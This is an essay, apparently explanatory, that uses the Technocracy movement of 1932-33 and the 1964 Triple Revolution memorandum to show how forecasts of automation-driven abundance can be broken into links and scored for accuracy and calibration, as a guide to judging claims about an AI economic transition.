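# What past promises of automated abundance teach about judging claims for an AI economic transition

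## What an abundance forecast claims and how it can be scored

Automated abundance is a state in which machines produce enough for everyone with little human labour. People have forecast it, or major progress toward it, several times since 1930. These forecasts are one kind of transition claim, a forecast that a technology will change output, jobs or incomes across an economy by some date. In 2026 most transition claims concern artificial intelligence.

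The best-known earlier cases fall between 1932 and the late 1980s. The Technocracy movement of 1932 and 1933 wanted engineers to run the North American economy. The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964 asked the US president for a guaranteed income, a minimum payment to everyone whether or not they work, because its signers expected automation to break the link between jobs and pay. A US government commission on automation made a more moderate forecast in 1966. Soviet scientists proposed OGAS, a national computer network for managing the planned economy. Chile's government built Project Cybersyn between 1971 and 1973 to help steer nationalised industry. In the early 1980s, forecasters estimated how many robots American industry would use by 1990. General Motors spent heavily on automation in the same decade and tried a lights-out factory, a plant or part of one that runs without workers present.

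### Six links

A forecast of automated abundance sounds like one statement about machines. It contains at least six, and each depends on the one before it.

1. Capability: a machine can do the task.
2. Adoption: firms buy the machine and use it.
3. Productivity: output per hour of work rises.
4. Employment: total employment falls.
5. Distribution: wages no longer reach everyone, so incomes have to come by some new route.
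6. Politics: governments set up that route and keep paying for it.

Any link in the chain can hold while the next one fails, and a forecaster need not commit to all of them. Someone who predicts a certain number of factory robots by a certain year is making a claim only about capability and adoption. To justify a guaranteed income by pointing to those robots, an advocate needs every link through distribution to hold, and needs the politics to work as well.

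Suppose, with invented numbers, that each link has an 80 percent chance of holding once the one before it has held. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, about 26 percent. A person can think every step likely and still have no business expecting the conclusion. (A critic can make any forecast look silly this way by cutting it into enough steps, so the steps have to be ones that really can fail separately.)

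Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, draw a coarser distinction. They say that debates about AI and the economy conflate how far the technology will advance, how it will affect the economy, and what governments should do about it. They asked economists, AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting) for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. These forecasts showed that the experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of very capable systems, and less about how soon such systems would arrive. The sample was small, with 69 economists, but if the result is right, better evidence about capability will not settle the argument.

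Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first use to general use, is the step between capability and adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language models behind chatbots, from the products that companies build on it and from the diffusion of those products. He points out that testing a model does not show whether the products are useful. How fast diffusion appears depends on the measure, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out two positions on its speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which suggests very fast diffusion. People who expect slow diffusion reply that sign-ups are the wrong measure, since regulators, liability lawyers and managers all have to act before a technology becomes deeply embedded in an economy.

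Some of that delay comes from complementary investment, which is the spending on redesign, training, data and other equipment that a new technology needs before it becomes productive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives this as a likely reason why generative AI showed large gains in experiments but only modest ones in labour-force surveys and administrative records. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) summarises the point as "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity", where "exposure" means that AI could affect a task.

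Some forecasters assign a number to each link and multiply the numbers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9 percent) by the average productivity effect on those tasks (175.1 percent) and labour's share of costs (57 percent). This gives a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, or roughly 1.8 percent a year. The calculation has no term for adoption. It assumes that automation will be profitable because running the models costs so little compared with professional wages. If firms had automated only half of those tasks by the end of the decade, the same calculation would give a gain of 10 percent.

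### The bank teller

Cash machines took over a bank teller's most common tasks, handing out money and accepting deposits. The claims about capability and adoption were both correct. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, counts more than 400,000 machines in the United States. The productivity claim was also correct, at least for individual branches. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004.

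The predicted fall in teller employment did not follow. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, 43 percent more in urban areas. With 65 percent as many tellers per branch and 1.43 times as many branches, the total comes to 93 percent of the original number, so new branches alone made up for about four-fifths of the cut. Bessen adds that the remaining work, dealing with customers and selling them services, became more valuable to the banks.

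He was writing in 2015, when the decline was already under way. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has dropped nearly 30 percent since 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and expects the number to fall another 13 percent by 2035. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, attributes the drop mainly to mobile banking. The cash machine had automated a task inside the branch, whereas the phone removed most reasons for going there. The share of customers who used branches as their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. He also credits a 2000 US law that gave electronic signatures the same legal force as ink.

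A 1980s forecast that machines would eliminate bank tellers' jobs was wrong for about thirty years and then substantially right, but because of a different machine. Whether the forecast counts as correct depends on the date it gave for the job losses.

### Productivity, hours and jobs

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the official method: divide an index of real output (output with price changes taken out) by an index of the hours that everyone works, including business owners and unpaid family members. Output is therefore productivity times hours, and for small changes

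growth in hours ≈ growth in output − growth in productivity.

Hours worked fall only when output grows more slowly than productivity. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, output in the US nonfarm business sector grew 2.7 percent a year and productivity 2.3 percent, so hours grew 0.4 percent a year. If productivity had grown 3 percent and output 2 percent, hours would have shrunk by about 1 percent a year, or 9 percent in a decade.

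How fast output grows depends partly on aggregate demand, the total spending on goods and services in an economy. A forecaster who holds output fixed while productivity rises will always predict mass unemployment, because fewer workers are needed to produce the same output. Economists call this the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Treating new demand as guaranteed is equally a mistake. According to Karger and colleagues, standard models predict that rapid technological change has no effect on employment in the long run, but leave the short-run effect undetermined.

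Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to machines, whatever happens to total employment. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he wrote of labour-saving methods "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", though he expected the problem to pass. Cash machines displaced tellers from individual branches without causing technological unemployment. Bessen found the same pattern in American manufacturing, which lost 5 million jobs over three decades while employment in the rest of the economy grew enough to offset the loss. That growth is little consolation to a machinist who lost a job, which is one reason to distinguish the two terms.

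Rising productivity also does not determine who receives the extra output, which is the subject of the distribution link. In the third quarter of 2026, US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, while the share of output paid to workers was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947.

Small differences in productivity growth lead to large differences in output per hour over time because growth compounds. If output per hour grows at an annual rate *g*, it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting level after *t* years, and it doubles when *t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time, giving 36 years at 2 percent and 24 years at 3 percent. The exact figures are slightly lower.

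| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (US average, 2007–2019) | 46.6 | 2.1 |
| 2.0% | 35.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.2% (US average since 1947) | 31.9 | 3.0 |
| 3.0% | 23.4 | 4.4 |

This gives a quick test of any promise with a date. To double in ten years, output per hour would have to grow about 7.2 percent a year, more than three times the US average since 1947. A single strong quarter is weak evidence of such a change. Output per hour grew at a 4.9 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026, but by 2.4 percent over the full year to that quarter.

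### Scoring a forecast

Scoring an old forecast takes four steps, whether it comes from a manifesto or a consultant's table. The scorer quotes the claim in the forecaster's own words, finds the date by which it should have come true and the measure that would show whether it did, and compares the claim with the outcome. If the two differ, the scorer asks which part of the forecast's reasoning failed.

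In the 1980s, many people believed that cash machines would soon make bank tellers obsolete. This forecast is hard to score because "soon" is not a date. If we allow twenty years and count teller jobs, it failed at the employment link, although the capability, adoption and productivity links held.

The hard part of scoring a forecast is often finding its date and measure. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little, largely because so many were too vague to judge. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is not, because nobody can say how many services count as "many" or what a machine's IQ is. Even a precise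 forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that might have settled it disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

A vague or undated forecast can be scored only if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result. Otherwise, it should not count as a failure, however foolish it now sounds.

Forecasts should be scored on confidence as well as accuracy. Forecasters are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about seven in ten of the things they call 70 percent likely happen. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50 percent confidence and overconfident if she claimed 90. Muehlhauser could not judge the calibration of most old forecasts because they gave no confidence level or only a word like "likely". Recent surveys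 are better designed for this. Karger and colleagues asked economists for low, middle and high figures for growth, with written rules for deciding the outcome. The pooled forecast for annual US growth in the five years to 2030 ran from 0.7 percent at the 10th percentile to 4.6 percent at the 90th. If the group is well calibrated, the actual figure should fall within such a range eight times in ten.

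Poorly calibrated forecasts can be too cautious as well as too enthusiastic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzed 38 questions with known answers and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

Forecasters can also score well by answering easy questions, such as whether the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. A fair test therefore checks whether their forecasts beat a simple baseline, like extending the past trend in a straight line. For labour productivity, that baseline is growth of 2.2 percent a year, the rate since 1947.

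It also helps to compare a new forecast with a set of past cases, called a reference class. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews several. In one study of technology forecasts that named a year, 38 to 39 percent of those looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those looking further. Another study checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, but in every other field fewer than half were. An AI forecast made today for 2045 could belong to the long-range class or the computing class, so the starting estimate of its chance of success could be 14 percent or about 80 percent.

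Neither figure deserves much weight. Muehlhauser looked at the same studies and thought most of the defects he had listed applied to them. The studies also mainly concern whether a technology would arrive, which covers the early links in the chain but not jobs, incomes or politics. Only a handful of cases cover the whole chain, and they are not a random sample, because spectacular failures are easier to remember than forecasts that quietly came true.

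Scorers bring their own biases. Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Muehlhauser wrote, warns that the people who score its predictions are typically the people who made them. Someone scoring the forecasts of 1932 or 1964 is instead tempted to be too harsh, because they know how things turned out and can always find a reading of a loose sentence that makes it wrong. The easiest protection is to fix the wording, the date and the measure before looking up the outcome.

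## The Technocracy movement, 1932 to 1933

In the winter of 1932 to 1933, with about a quarter of American workers unemployed, a group of engineers in New York offered the country an explanation of the Depression. They said that machines had made most human labour unnecessary, that wages could therefore no longer distribute what the machines produced, and that engineers would have to run the continent's industry and share out the product. They called this system Technocracy, meaning government by science. Keynes had described technological unemployment as temporary in 1930, but Howard Scott, the group's leader, expected it to grow until it destroyed the economic system.

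### From the Technical Alliance to Columbia

Much of the argument came from the economist Thorstein Veblen. In magazine essays of 1919, which became the book *The Engineers and the Price System*, he wrote that business owners held output down to keep profits up, and that technicians should take control of industry from them. "Price system" was his term for an economy in which prices and profits determine what gets made. The historian Howard Segal, quoted in the online notes *Technocracy*, reports that Veblen expected his changes to raise industrial output by 300 to 1,200 percent.

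Scott started the Technical Alliance in New York in 1919 as an early attempt to organise such technicians. *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) covers its short history. The prospectus listed the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz, the physicist Richard Tolman, the accountant Stuart Chase and Veblen himself, but a colleague of Veblen's wrote that most of the people listed had not been consulted. Guido Marx, whom Veblen had invited to lecture on the social role of engineers, met Scott and could not believe he was a trained technician. The Alliance studied waste in industry and did paid research for railway unions and for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. In 1921 its executive committee asked Scott for the accounts. He refused, and the group fell apart.

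Scott spent the next decade in Greenwich Village, telling anyone who would listen that energy was the basis of civilisation. According to Time, he also ran a small floor-polish business for a while. He got a second chance when Walter Rautenstrauch, the head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave him a room there. In April 1930 Scott began directing the Energy Survey of North America from that room. Some former Alliance members and the geophysicist M. King Hubbert joined him, and an architects' relief committee supplied 20 to 30 unemployed draftsmen.

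The Survey had a sensible enough plan, which was to chart the energy used, workers employed, hours worked and volume produced for each of 3,000 commodities from 1830 onwards. By August 1932 the draftsmen had finished about 150 charts, or 5 percent of the total, but Scott was already announcing the end of the price system.

### What the movement forecast

Scott presented some results to the American Statistical Association in June 1932. According to the economist Thayer Watkins, the main one was that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 and was falling while output kept rising. Time's *Science* column put the peak in 1918.

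*Introduction to Technocracy*, which Ackerman, Ward and colleagues (1933) assembled from the group's papers, sets out the movement's reasoning. It argues that a young industry hires more people as it grows, but that machines later replace workers faster than the industry expands, and employment falls. American railways employed 2.16 million people in 1920 and 1.52 million in 1930, although they carried 6 percent more freight in 1929 than in 1920. Car makers built a third more cars in 1929 than in 1923 with about 15,000 fewer workers.

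None of that is far-fetched, but displacement in railways and car plants becomes mass unemployment only if no other industry hires the people who lose their jobs. Ackerman and colleagues accepted that new industries had hired displaced workers after 1850, but thought this had ended because the factories that make machines had been mechanised too. They also assumed that output was growing faster than people could consume it. The movement's study course, largely Hubbert's work and now online as the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), states as a principle that the public's capacity to consume is "definitely limited and finite". This is a version of the lump of labour fallacy. The whole forecast depended on that limit, for which the movement had much less evidence than it had for mechanisation.

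In August 1932 the group told the *New York Times* that unemployment would rise "until a maximum is reached, which will bring about the collapse of the system". This forecast had no date, but other versions did. *Technocracy* (Hardcastle, 1933), a hostile article in a British socialist monthly, cites a forecast that American unemployment would jump from about 12 million to about 25 million by 1934. *Time* reported a more careful claim, that half of the 12 to 14 million people then out of work would still have no job if every factory went back to its 1929 output.

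Newspapers began covering Technocracy heavily in December 1932. One journalist estimated that publishers brought out about a book a day on the subject for some weeks. A Manhattan dance hall named a dance after it, and a shop in Monrovia, California, advertised a "Pre-Technocracy Clearance Sale". The cover of The Technocrats Magazine (1933) set out two possible futures: thirty million out of work in 1933, or $20,000 a year for every family. Technocracy clubs may have had as many as a quarter of a million members at their height, according to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*. Much of the press coverage was critical, and in the five weeks from Christmas the *New York Times* printed 18 articles in favour and 38 against.

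### The errors in the figures

Scott's audience remembered his examples more than his theory, and John Van Deventer, editor of the trade magazine *Iron Age*, checked some of them. *Denouement*, a Simon Fraser University web page on the movement's decline, reports his results. Scott had claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold, but Van Deventer found a 23-fold rise over fifty years. Scott had also claimed that a flour mill worker produced 30,000 barrels a day, and Van Deventer put the true figure at 500.

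A 23-fold rise in fifty years is still 6.5 percent a year, which is extraordinary. That was enough to show that machines were changing industry quickly, but Scott needed his exaggerated numbers to claim that workers were about to become unnecessary.

Many of the errors came from treating the best plants as typical. Ackerman and colleagues wrote that labour per unit of output was "approaching the limit of zero in all our best practices". Their iron figure came from the "best blast furnace technique", with which thirty men could make 300,000 tons a year. That is 10,000 tons each, 400 times the 25 tons of a century earlier. Wayne Parrish, a sympathetic journalist, used 4,000 tons each, a 160-fold rise. With Scott's 650-fold figure, the movement had three multiples for one industry, and none was an average. The claim that 4,000 men could have planted the entire 1929 wheat crop likewise assumed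 the best equipment in existence on every field.

Ackerman and colleagues printed totals for the whole flour-milling industry, so we can check the famous claim against them. In 1929 American mills ground 546 million bushels of wheat with 27,000 wage earners. A barrel of flour takes about 4.5 bushels, so the industry made roughly 121 million barrels, or about 4,500 per worker. Over 300 working days, that is 15 barrels per worker per day. At the claimed 30,000 barrels per worker per day, thirteen or fourteen people could have milled all the flour in the United States. Even Van Deventer's figure of 500 looks like one for a large modern mill, or for only some of its staff. Between 1899 and 1929, output per flour worker rose 38 percent, or 1.1 percent a year.

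Besides relying on the best plants, the figures left out the labour needed to build the modern mills and furnaces, fuel them, and move their products, as Hardcastle noticed. Scott once cited a machine that could surface eight miles of road a day with two workers. Temple (1944) points out in *Technocracy* that about 35 trucks had to feed it constantly and a large gang of labourers had to build the feeder lanes. Temple adds that Scott sometimes described plants that were only ideas as though they were running. James Withrow, who chaired chemical engineering at Ohio State University, recalled hearing Scott give several examples from his own field in the Ohio State Engineer's *What They Say About Technocracy* (1933). Withrow thought every one of them was probably wrong, though he still saw "much good" in the project.

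Some of the Survey's own numbers pointed the other way. According to Time, the steel industry used 600 million hours of work to make 11 million tons in 1900, and 770 million hours to make 58 million tons in 1929. Output per hour rose fourfold, but total hours still rose 28 percent because customers wanted more than five times as much steel. (Time gave 70 hours a ton for 1900, but its totals work out to 55.)

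Hardcastle used the technocrats' own statement that employment in factories as a whole fell 6 percent between 1920 and 1929 while production rose 36 percent. He put the resulting growth in output per worker at nearly 7 percent a year, but it compounds to about 4.2 percent. That is a fast rate, and with it factories lost about 0.7 percent of their jobs each year. At that pace, factory employment would have taken about a hundred years to halve.

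### Energy certificates

The movement's remedy was to replace money with accounts kept in energy. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) describes this system in the most detail.

1. Engineers run the industry of the whole continent as one system and measure the energy it converts over a period of 14 or 15 months.
2. They subtract the energy that goes into running, replacing and expanding the plant, and into public services such as health care, local transport and a minimum of housing.
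3. They divide what remains equally among everyone over 25, whatever work each person does. Younger people receive an allowance.
4. They charge for each good according to the energy used to make it.
5. A buyer signs over a certificate, and a machine deducts the charge. In Fezer's example, a man with 13,090 units buys a pair of shoes for 23 and has 13,067 left.
6. The machine records what he bought, and planners use these records to match production to consumption.

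Nobody could save, lend or give away the units, and unused ones would lapse when the period ended. Sellers would not collect them either, so no one could build up a fortune. Time reported that people would work 660 hours a year, while The Spectator's *Technocracy* (1933) described a four-day week of four hours a day.

The scheme does deal with a problem the engineers could see around them, factories closing for lack of customers with money. The certificates always add up to the energy used to make the goods available, so the public can buy, in total, everything the factories make. But equal shares do not require energy units, since a government could pay everyone the same income in dollars and leave prices alone.

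The scheme breaks down because it charges by energy. Suppose a factory-made table and a handmade table each take 50 units of energy to make, and a cabinetmaker needs 33 hours to build the handmade one. Five cabinetmakers working the movement's 660 hours a year can make 100 handmade tables. Both kinds carry the same 50-unit charge, so 400 people ask for a handmade one and 300 go without. The planners cannot use the energy charge to decide which 300.

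In a money economy, the price of the handmade table would rise until only about 100 people wanted one, and the higher earnings would lead others to learn the trade. The engineers could imitate this by charging 90 units. They would collect 9,000 units for tables that used 5,000 units of energy, so the charge would be a price again. If they kept charging 50, they would have to allocate the tables by queue, by lottery, or by an official's judgment of who deserved one.

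Fezer left human effort out of the calculation because it came to less than 2 percent of the energy used. That is reasonable for measuring energy, but energy use is no guide to scarcity. An hour of a cabinetmaker's time uses hardly any energy, yet burning more coal does not produce more cabinetmakers. Energy use is also no guide to the scarcity of lakeside land. Two cottages may take equal energy to build and heat, but far more people will want the one on the shore.

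He answered that scarcity would be over, and wrote that the certificate is "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". That is candid, but it means the system works only when everything people want is plentiful. Machines might make flour and steel plentiful, but they could not do the same for lakeshore.

### The radio address and the split

On 13 January 1933 Scott spoke to about 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York, and radio stations across the country carried the speech. Many listeners expected him to say how the change would come about. He told them that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power", and wished everybody a happy landing. One journalist wrote that he groped for words and left many sentences half-finished. Scott later said that he had been drugged.

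The American Engineering Council, which represented the profession Scott wanted to put in charge, called technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated", according to Time's *Science* column on the week of the speech. Simon Fraser University's account says the Council also accused the technocrats of unprofessional activity, questionable data and unwarranted conclusions. On 18 January, Columbia's president said the university had no academic connection with them. Within a week, Rautenstrauch and three others had resigned from the group, saying they disagreed with some of Scott's statements. One of them was Frederick Ackerman, an architect who had been with Scott since the Technical Alliance.

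The speech probably did more damage than the errors. Few newspaper readers could check the blast furnace figures that Technocracy had asked them to trust, but anyone with a radio could hear that Scott had no plan. He had a great deal to say about machines and almost nothing about how a government would take over industry or keep issuing the certificates.

Two organisations claimed to carry on the movement. Harold Loeb, a writer whose book *Life in a Technocracy* described a future technocratic society, became a leader of the Continental Committee on Technocracy, while Scott led Technocracy Inc. The two groups tried to unite at a convention in Chicago in June 1933, where someone asked Scott what he would do if factory owners refused to cooperate. He replied with a crude suggestion involving a bayonet, and the meeting broke up. Three decades later, he wrote in letters published in *History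 and Purpose of Technocracy* (Scott, 1965) that the movement had never contemplated force.

Loeb and several colleagues worked on a federal survey of how much American industry could produce. Their committee collapsed in 1936. Technocracy Inc., which adopted grey suits, grey cars and a circular emblem, lasted much longer. Adair thinks its membership was largest between 1938 and 1940, well after the newspapers had lost interest. It predicted that the price system would collapse in 1937, and later that it would collapse before 1940. Adair writes that this was "in no conceivable sense realized". Canada banned the organisation in 1940 and lifted the ban in 1943. Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor who had led its branch in Regina, was Elon Musk's maternal grandfather, but this is not evidence for or against Musk's own forecasts.

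In 1942 Technocracy Inc. spent about $100,000 on newspaper advertisements, according to Temple, and its supporters called on President Roosevelt to put Scott in charge of national defence. Membership declined after 1948. Some members were still meeting in Vancouver when Adair studied them two decades later, but by then they had become vague about when the predicted collapse would come.

In 1956 Hubbert, then an oil-company geologist, forecast that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, and that record stood until 2018, when shale drilling pushed production past it. The Technocracy book had also plotted growth curves for industries and looked for the point where expansion slows. The method works better for oil, a fixed stock that drilling uses up, than for jobs, because the amount of work is not fixed.

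### Jobs after 1933

The forecast of 25 million unemployed by 1934 was far too high. Estimates for March 1933, near the bottom of the Depression, range from 13.6 to 16 million, and the usual later estimate of the 1934 average is about 11 million.

Manufacturing employed about 10.7 million people in both 1919 and 1929, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' long series, and by 1932, in the Depression, it employed about 7 million. A reader that year could fairly have said that factory employment had stopped growing, but a forecaster who extended the trend would have been badly wrong. Factories employed about 17.6 million people in 1943, some 65 percent more than in 1929.

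That was the height of war production, so it does not show that the economy would have recovered unaided. But it is evidence against the claim that machines had made workers unnecessary. Factories in 1943 had better machines than in 1929 and employed far more people, because the government was buying everything they could make. The gain outlasted the war. Manufacturing employment peaked at around 19.5 million in 1979 and has since fallen below 13 million.

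Factory employment did peak and then decline, but sixty years after the date the technocrats gave, and the price system did not collapse when it happened. Payroll employment outside farming is now about five times its 1929 level, and most of the new jobs were in services. The technocrats' examples hardly mentioned services and were nearly all about making, growing or moving things.

### Idle capacity

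The movement was right that the country could produce far more than it did. In 1932 private production income was back at its 1916 level and construction was at its lowest since 1908, but the factories of 1929 were still standing. Ackerman and colleagues wrote that the collapse in the value of stocks and bonds "has in nowise affected the material items of our industrial plant". Many people in authority were slower to make this point. C. A. Norman, a professor of mechanical engineering at Ohio State, agreed that the country lacked neither resources nor skill, and he blamed the "economic set-up".

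*1930s Post-Scarcity Dreams* (Abbott, 2013) quotes a 1934 bulletin in which technocrats on the Continental Committee admitted to "fantastic figures" and bad jargon but argued that their underlying idea was sound. They held that material scarcity could end as soon as people decided to end it. For basic goods in 1934 this was at least arguable, given how much industrial plant stood unused.

The technocrats were wrong about the cause of mass unemployment. Unemployment had been low in 1929, and the machines of 1932 were nearly the same. Technology cannot have removed some ten million jobs in three years when firms bought very little new equipment. Spending had collapsed, which economists would now call a shortfall of aggregate demand, so firms closed plants that still worked. The technocrats saw the shortfall but took it for a permanent limit on how much people could consume, so they concluded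 that only a new economic system could reopen the plants.

One of the technocrats' forecasts, which implied 6 to 7 million unemployed (half of 12 to 14 million), came close. American output was back above its 1929 level by 1937, and the standard estimate of unemployment that year is 7.7 million, including people on government work relief. Unemployment was still high partly because productivity had risen, as the technocrats had predicted, and partly because the labour force was several million larger than in 1929. By 1944 unemployment was a little over 1 percent.

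## The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964

On 22 March, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that revived the idea that machines had broken the link between work and income. Like the technocrats, its signers thought that wages could no longer distribute everything the economy could produce. They proposed that the government keep money and prices and pay everyone an income, a simpler remedy than Howard Scott's energy certificates.

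The economy was much stronger in 1964 than in 1933. Output was growing, and official unemployment was about 5.5 percent. But unemployment had stayed above 5 percent since 1957, in good years as well as bad, and the committee attributed this to automation.

### The signers and the three revolutions

According to *The Triple Revolution*, a notice in the left-wing quarterly *Dissent*, three men prepared the memorandum. W. H. Ferry was vice-president of the Fund for the Republic, a foundation that ran a study centre in Santa Barbara. Gerard Piel published *Scientific American*, and Robert Theobald was a consulting economist who had already written a book in favour of a guaranteed income. *Fully Automated Luxury Socialism* (Elrod, 2018) traces much of their analysis to a 1962 report by the researcher Donald Michael, who coined the word "cybernation".

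Twenty-six people signed the letter to Johnson, including the chemist Linus Pauling; the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal; Michael Harrington, whose book *The Other America* had drawn attention to poverty; and James Boggs, a Black car worker and writer from Detroit. Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of the student left also signed, as did a retired brigadier general. A pamphlet edition from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) lists 34 signers, among them the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and the socialist Norman Thomas. Myrdal added that he was in broad agreement, "though not entirely so".

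The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and cybernation. Nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation but could no longer win a war. People everywhere were demanding full human rights, and the American civil rights movement was part of that demand. Nearly all of the text was about cybernation, the 1960s word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, described interlocking machines that could almost repair themselves and that a few people could control from computers. He insisted that this was new, not merely a continuation of 150 years of mechanisation.

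### Abundance without buyers

The committee's economic argument has six steps.

1. Cybernated machines can produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.
2. Most people get the right to consume by holding a job.
3. Workers who lose their jobs to machines fall back on unemployment insurance, pensions or welfare, which pay little.
4. They cannot buy what industry could make, so firms leave plant idle and lay off more workers.
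5. Poverty and spare capacity therefore exist side by side, and new investment does not cure this because it brings more machines.
6. Society has to distribute incomes by some route other than jobs.

This argument is better than the technocrats'. They had assumed that people could consume only so much, whereas the committee thought the poor wanted plenty of goods but couldn't afford them.

The memorandum's argument still has a gap at its fourth step. If a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the wage it saves goes to somebody as profit, lower prices for customers or pay for the people who build machines. Total spending falls only if those people hold on to the money and nobody borrows and spends it. That does happen, as it did on a huge scale after 1929, but it is a shortage of aggregate demand, which a government can also treat with tax cuts or public spending. The committee wrote that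 machines "absorb an increasing proportion of resources" without saying who received the income from them.

The committee offered a second explanation, that the abilities of machines were rising faster than those of many people. It quoted the labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, as saying that new machines had on average the skills of a high school graduate, at a time when 30 percent of students might drop out. If employers will not hire people without skills, giving customers more money to spend will not get those people jobs, though schooling might. The committee never said how much of the unemployment came from each cause.

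### The evidence and its weak points

The committee's main figure was productivity growth, which it put above 3.5 percent a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963. In his Commentary article *Automation and the State*, Ben Seligman, a union research director who signed the memorandum, reported that output per hour had grown 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947, about 3 percent from 1947 to 1960, and 3.6 percent from 1960 to 1963.

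Three years is a short period, and these three followed a recession. Output per hour usually rises quickly after a recession because firms put idle equipment and workers back to full use.

Growth of 3.5 percent a year is also far from unlimited. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 20 years. It would take 67 years before a tenth of the hours worked in 1964 could produce that year's output, and by then people would presumably want more than people had in 1964.

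The committee's second figure was that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced, and so pay for itself in four months. "As little as" makes this the best case, which Scott had also relied on with his blast furnaces. Yale Brozen, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated in 1963 that automating American manufacturing as fully as technology then allowed would cost $2.5 trillion. Manufacturing employed about 17 million people at roughly $100 a week, so this was almost thirty years' pay per worker. Both figures could be true, because the committee's was for the cheapest replacement and Brozen's covered all of manufacturing. Manufacturers were spending about $15 billion a year on new plant and equipment, and Brozen estimated that full automation would take two centuries at the current rate of modernisation.

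The employment figures look the most alarming. The committee credited private industry with creating only about 200,000 jobs "through its own efforts" between 1957 and 1962, or 5 percent of the 4.3 million created. It also wrote that well over half of the new jobs were in the public sector, mostly in teaching, so up to two million could have been in private firms. The committee must have excluded most of these because it thought something else had created them, presumably government orders, but it did not explain how it decided which to exclude. The period is also a poor one to generalise from, since it began at the top of a boom and included two recessions.

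The committee had a stronger case on unemployment. It argued that the official count of 4 million left out people who had given up looking, and that more than 8 million wanted work, which would have put the rate at about 10 percent instead of 5.5. Black unemployment was regularly more than twice the white rate at every level of education, and the rate for Black teenagers was about 30 percent. The criticism of the official count was fair, and the government now publishes wider measures alongside it. But people give up looking for work in any long period of weak hiring, whether machines or slow growth caused it.

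Some of the memorandum's other figures gave little support to its argument. The committee said that a permanently depressed class was developing, and cited the poorest fifth's share of income, which went from 4.9 percent in 1944 to 4.7 percent in 1963. That share was low, but it had hardly changed.

The memorandum's own figures on military and space spending counted against its argument. These purchases took 10 percent of national output and, by the committee's estimate, employed 6 to 8 million people directly and at least as many indirectly. The committee meant this as a warning that unemployment would be several times higher without this spending. But if government orders supported 12 million jobs or more, then spending could still create work in 1964, and cybernation had not yet broken the link between spending and jobs.

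### Forecasts and the hedge about pace

The committee wrote that "no responsible observer" would try to describe the exact pace of cybernation. This was sensible, but it makes the memorandum's forecast harder to judge. The committee also wrote that the change would not be complete overnight, but that it could not be left for three or four generations either. In the covering letter, it said it expected the change to force radical public measures "in the very near future".

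The hedge does not fit the proposals well, because whether a country needs a guaranteed income at once or in fifty years depends almost entirely on the pace of automation, which the committee declined to estimate.

It did make some forecasts that a reader can check.

| Forecast | Measure | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth will speed up | Output per hour | "From now on" | None |
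| Private industry will create no significant number of jobs | Private employment | "Coming years" | Cybernation proves particularly effective in certain service industries |
| Black unemployment will not drop substantially | Black unemployment rate | None given | None stated |

The condition on private jobs matters because services were the only part of the private economy still adding many jobs. The committee reported that "many authorities" expected computers to do well there, and drew its conclusion only "if this is the case". If service firms kept hiring because computers could not do the work, the forecast would not, strictly speaking, have been wrong, because its condition would not have been met. The committee's main proposal had no such condition. A few paragraphs later, the signers stated as fact that the link between jobs and incomes "is being broken".

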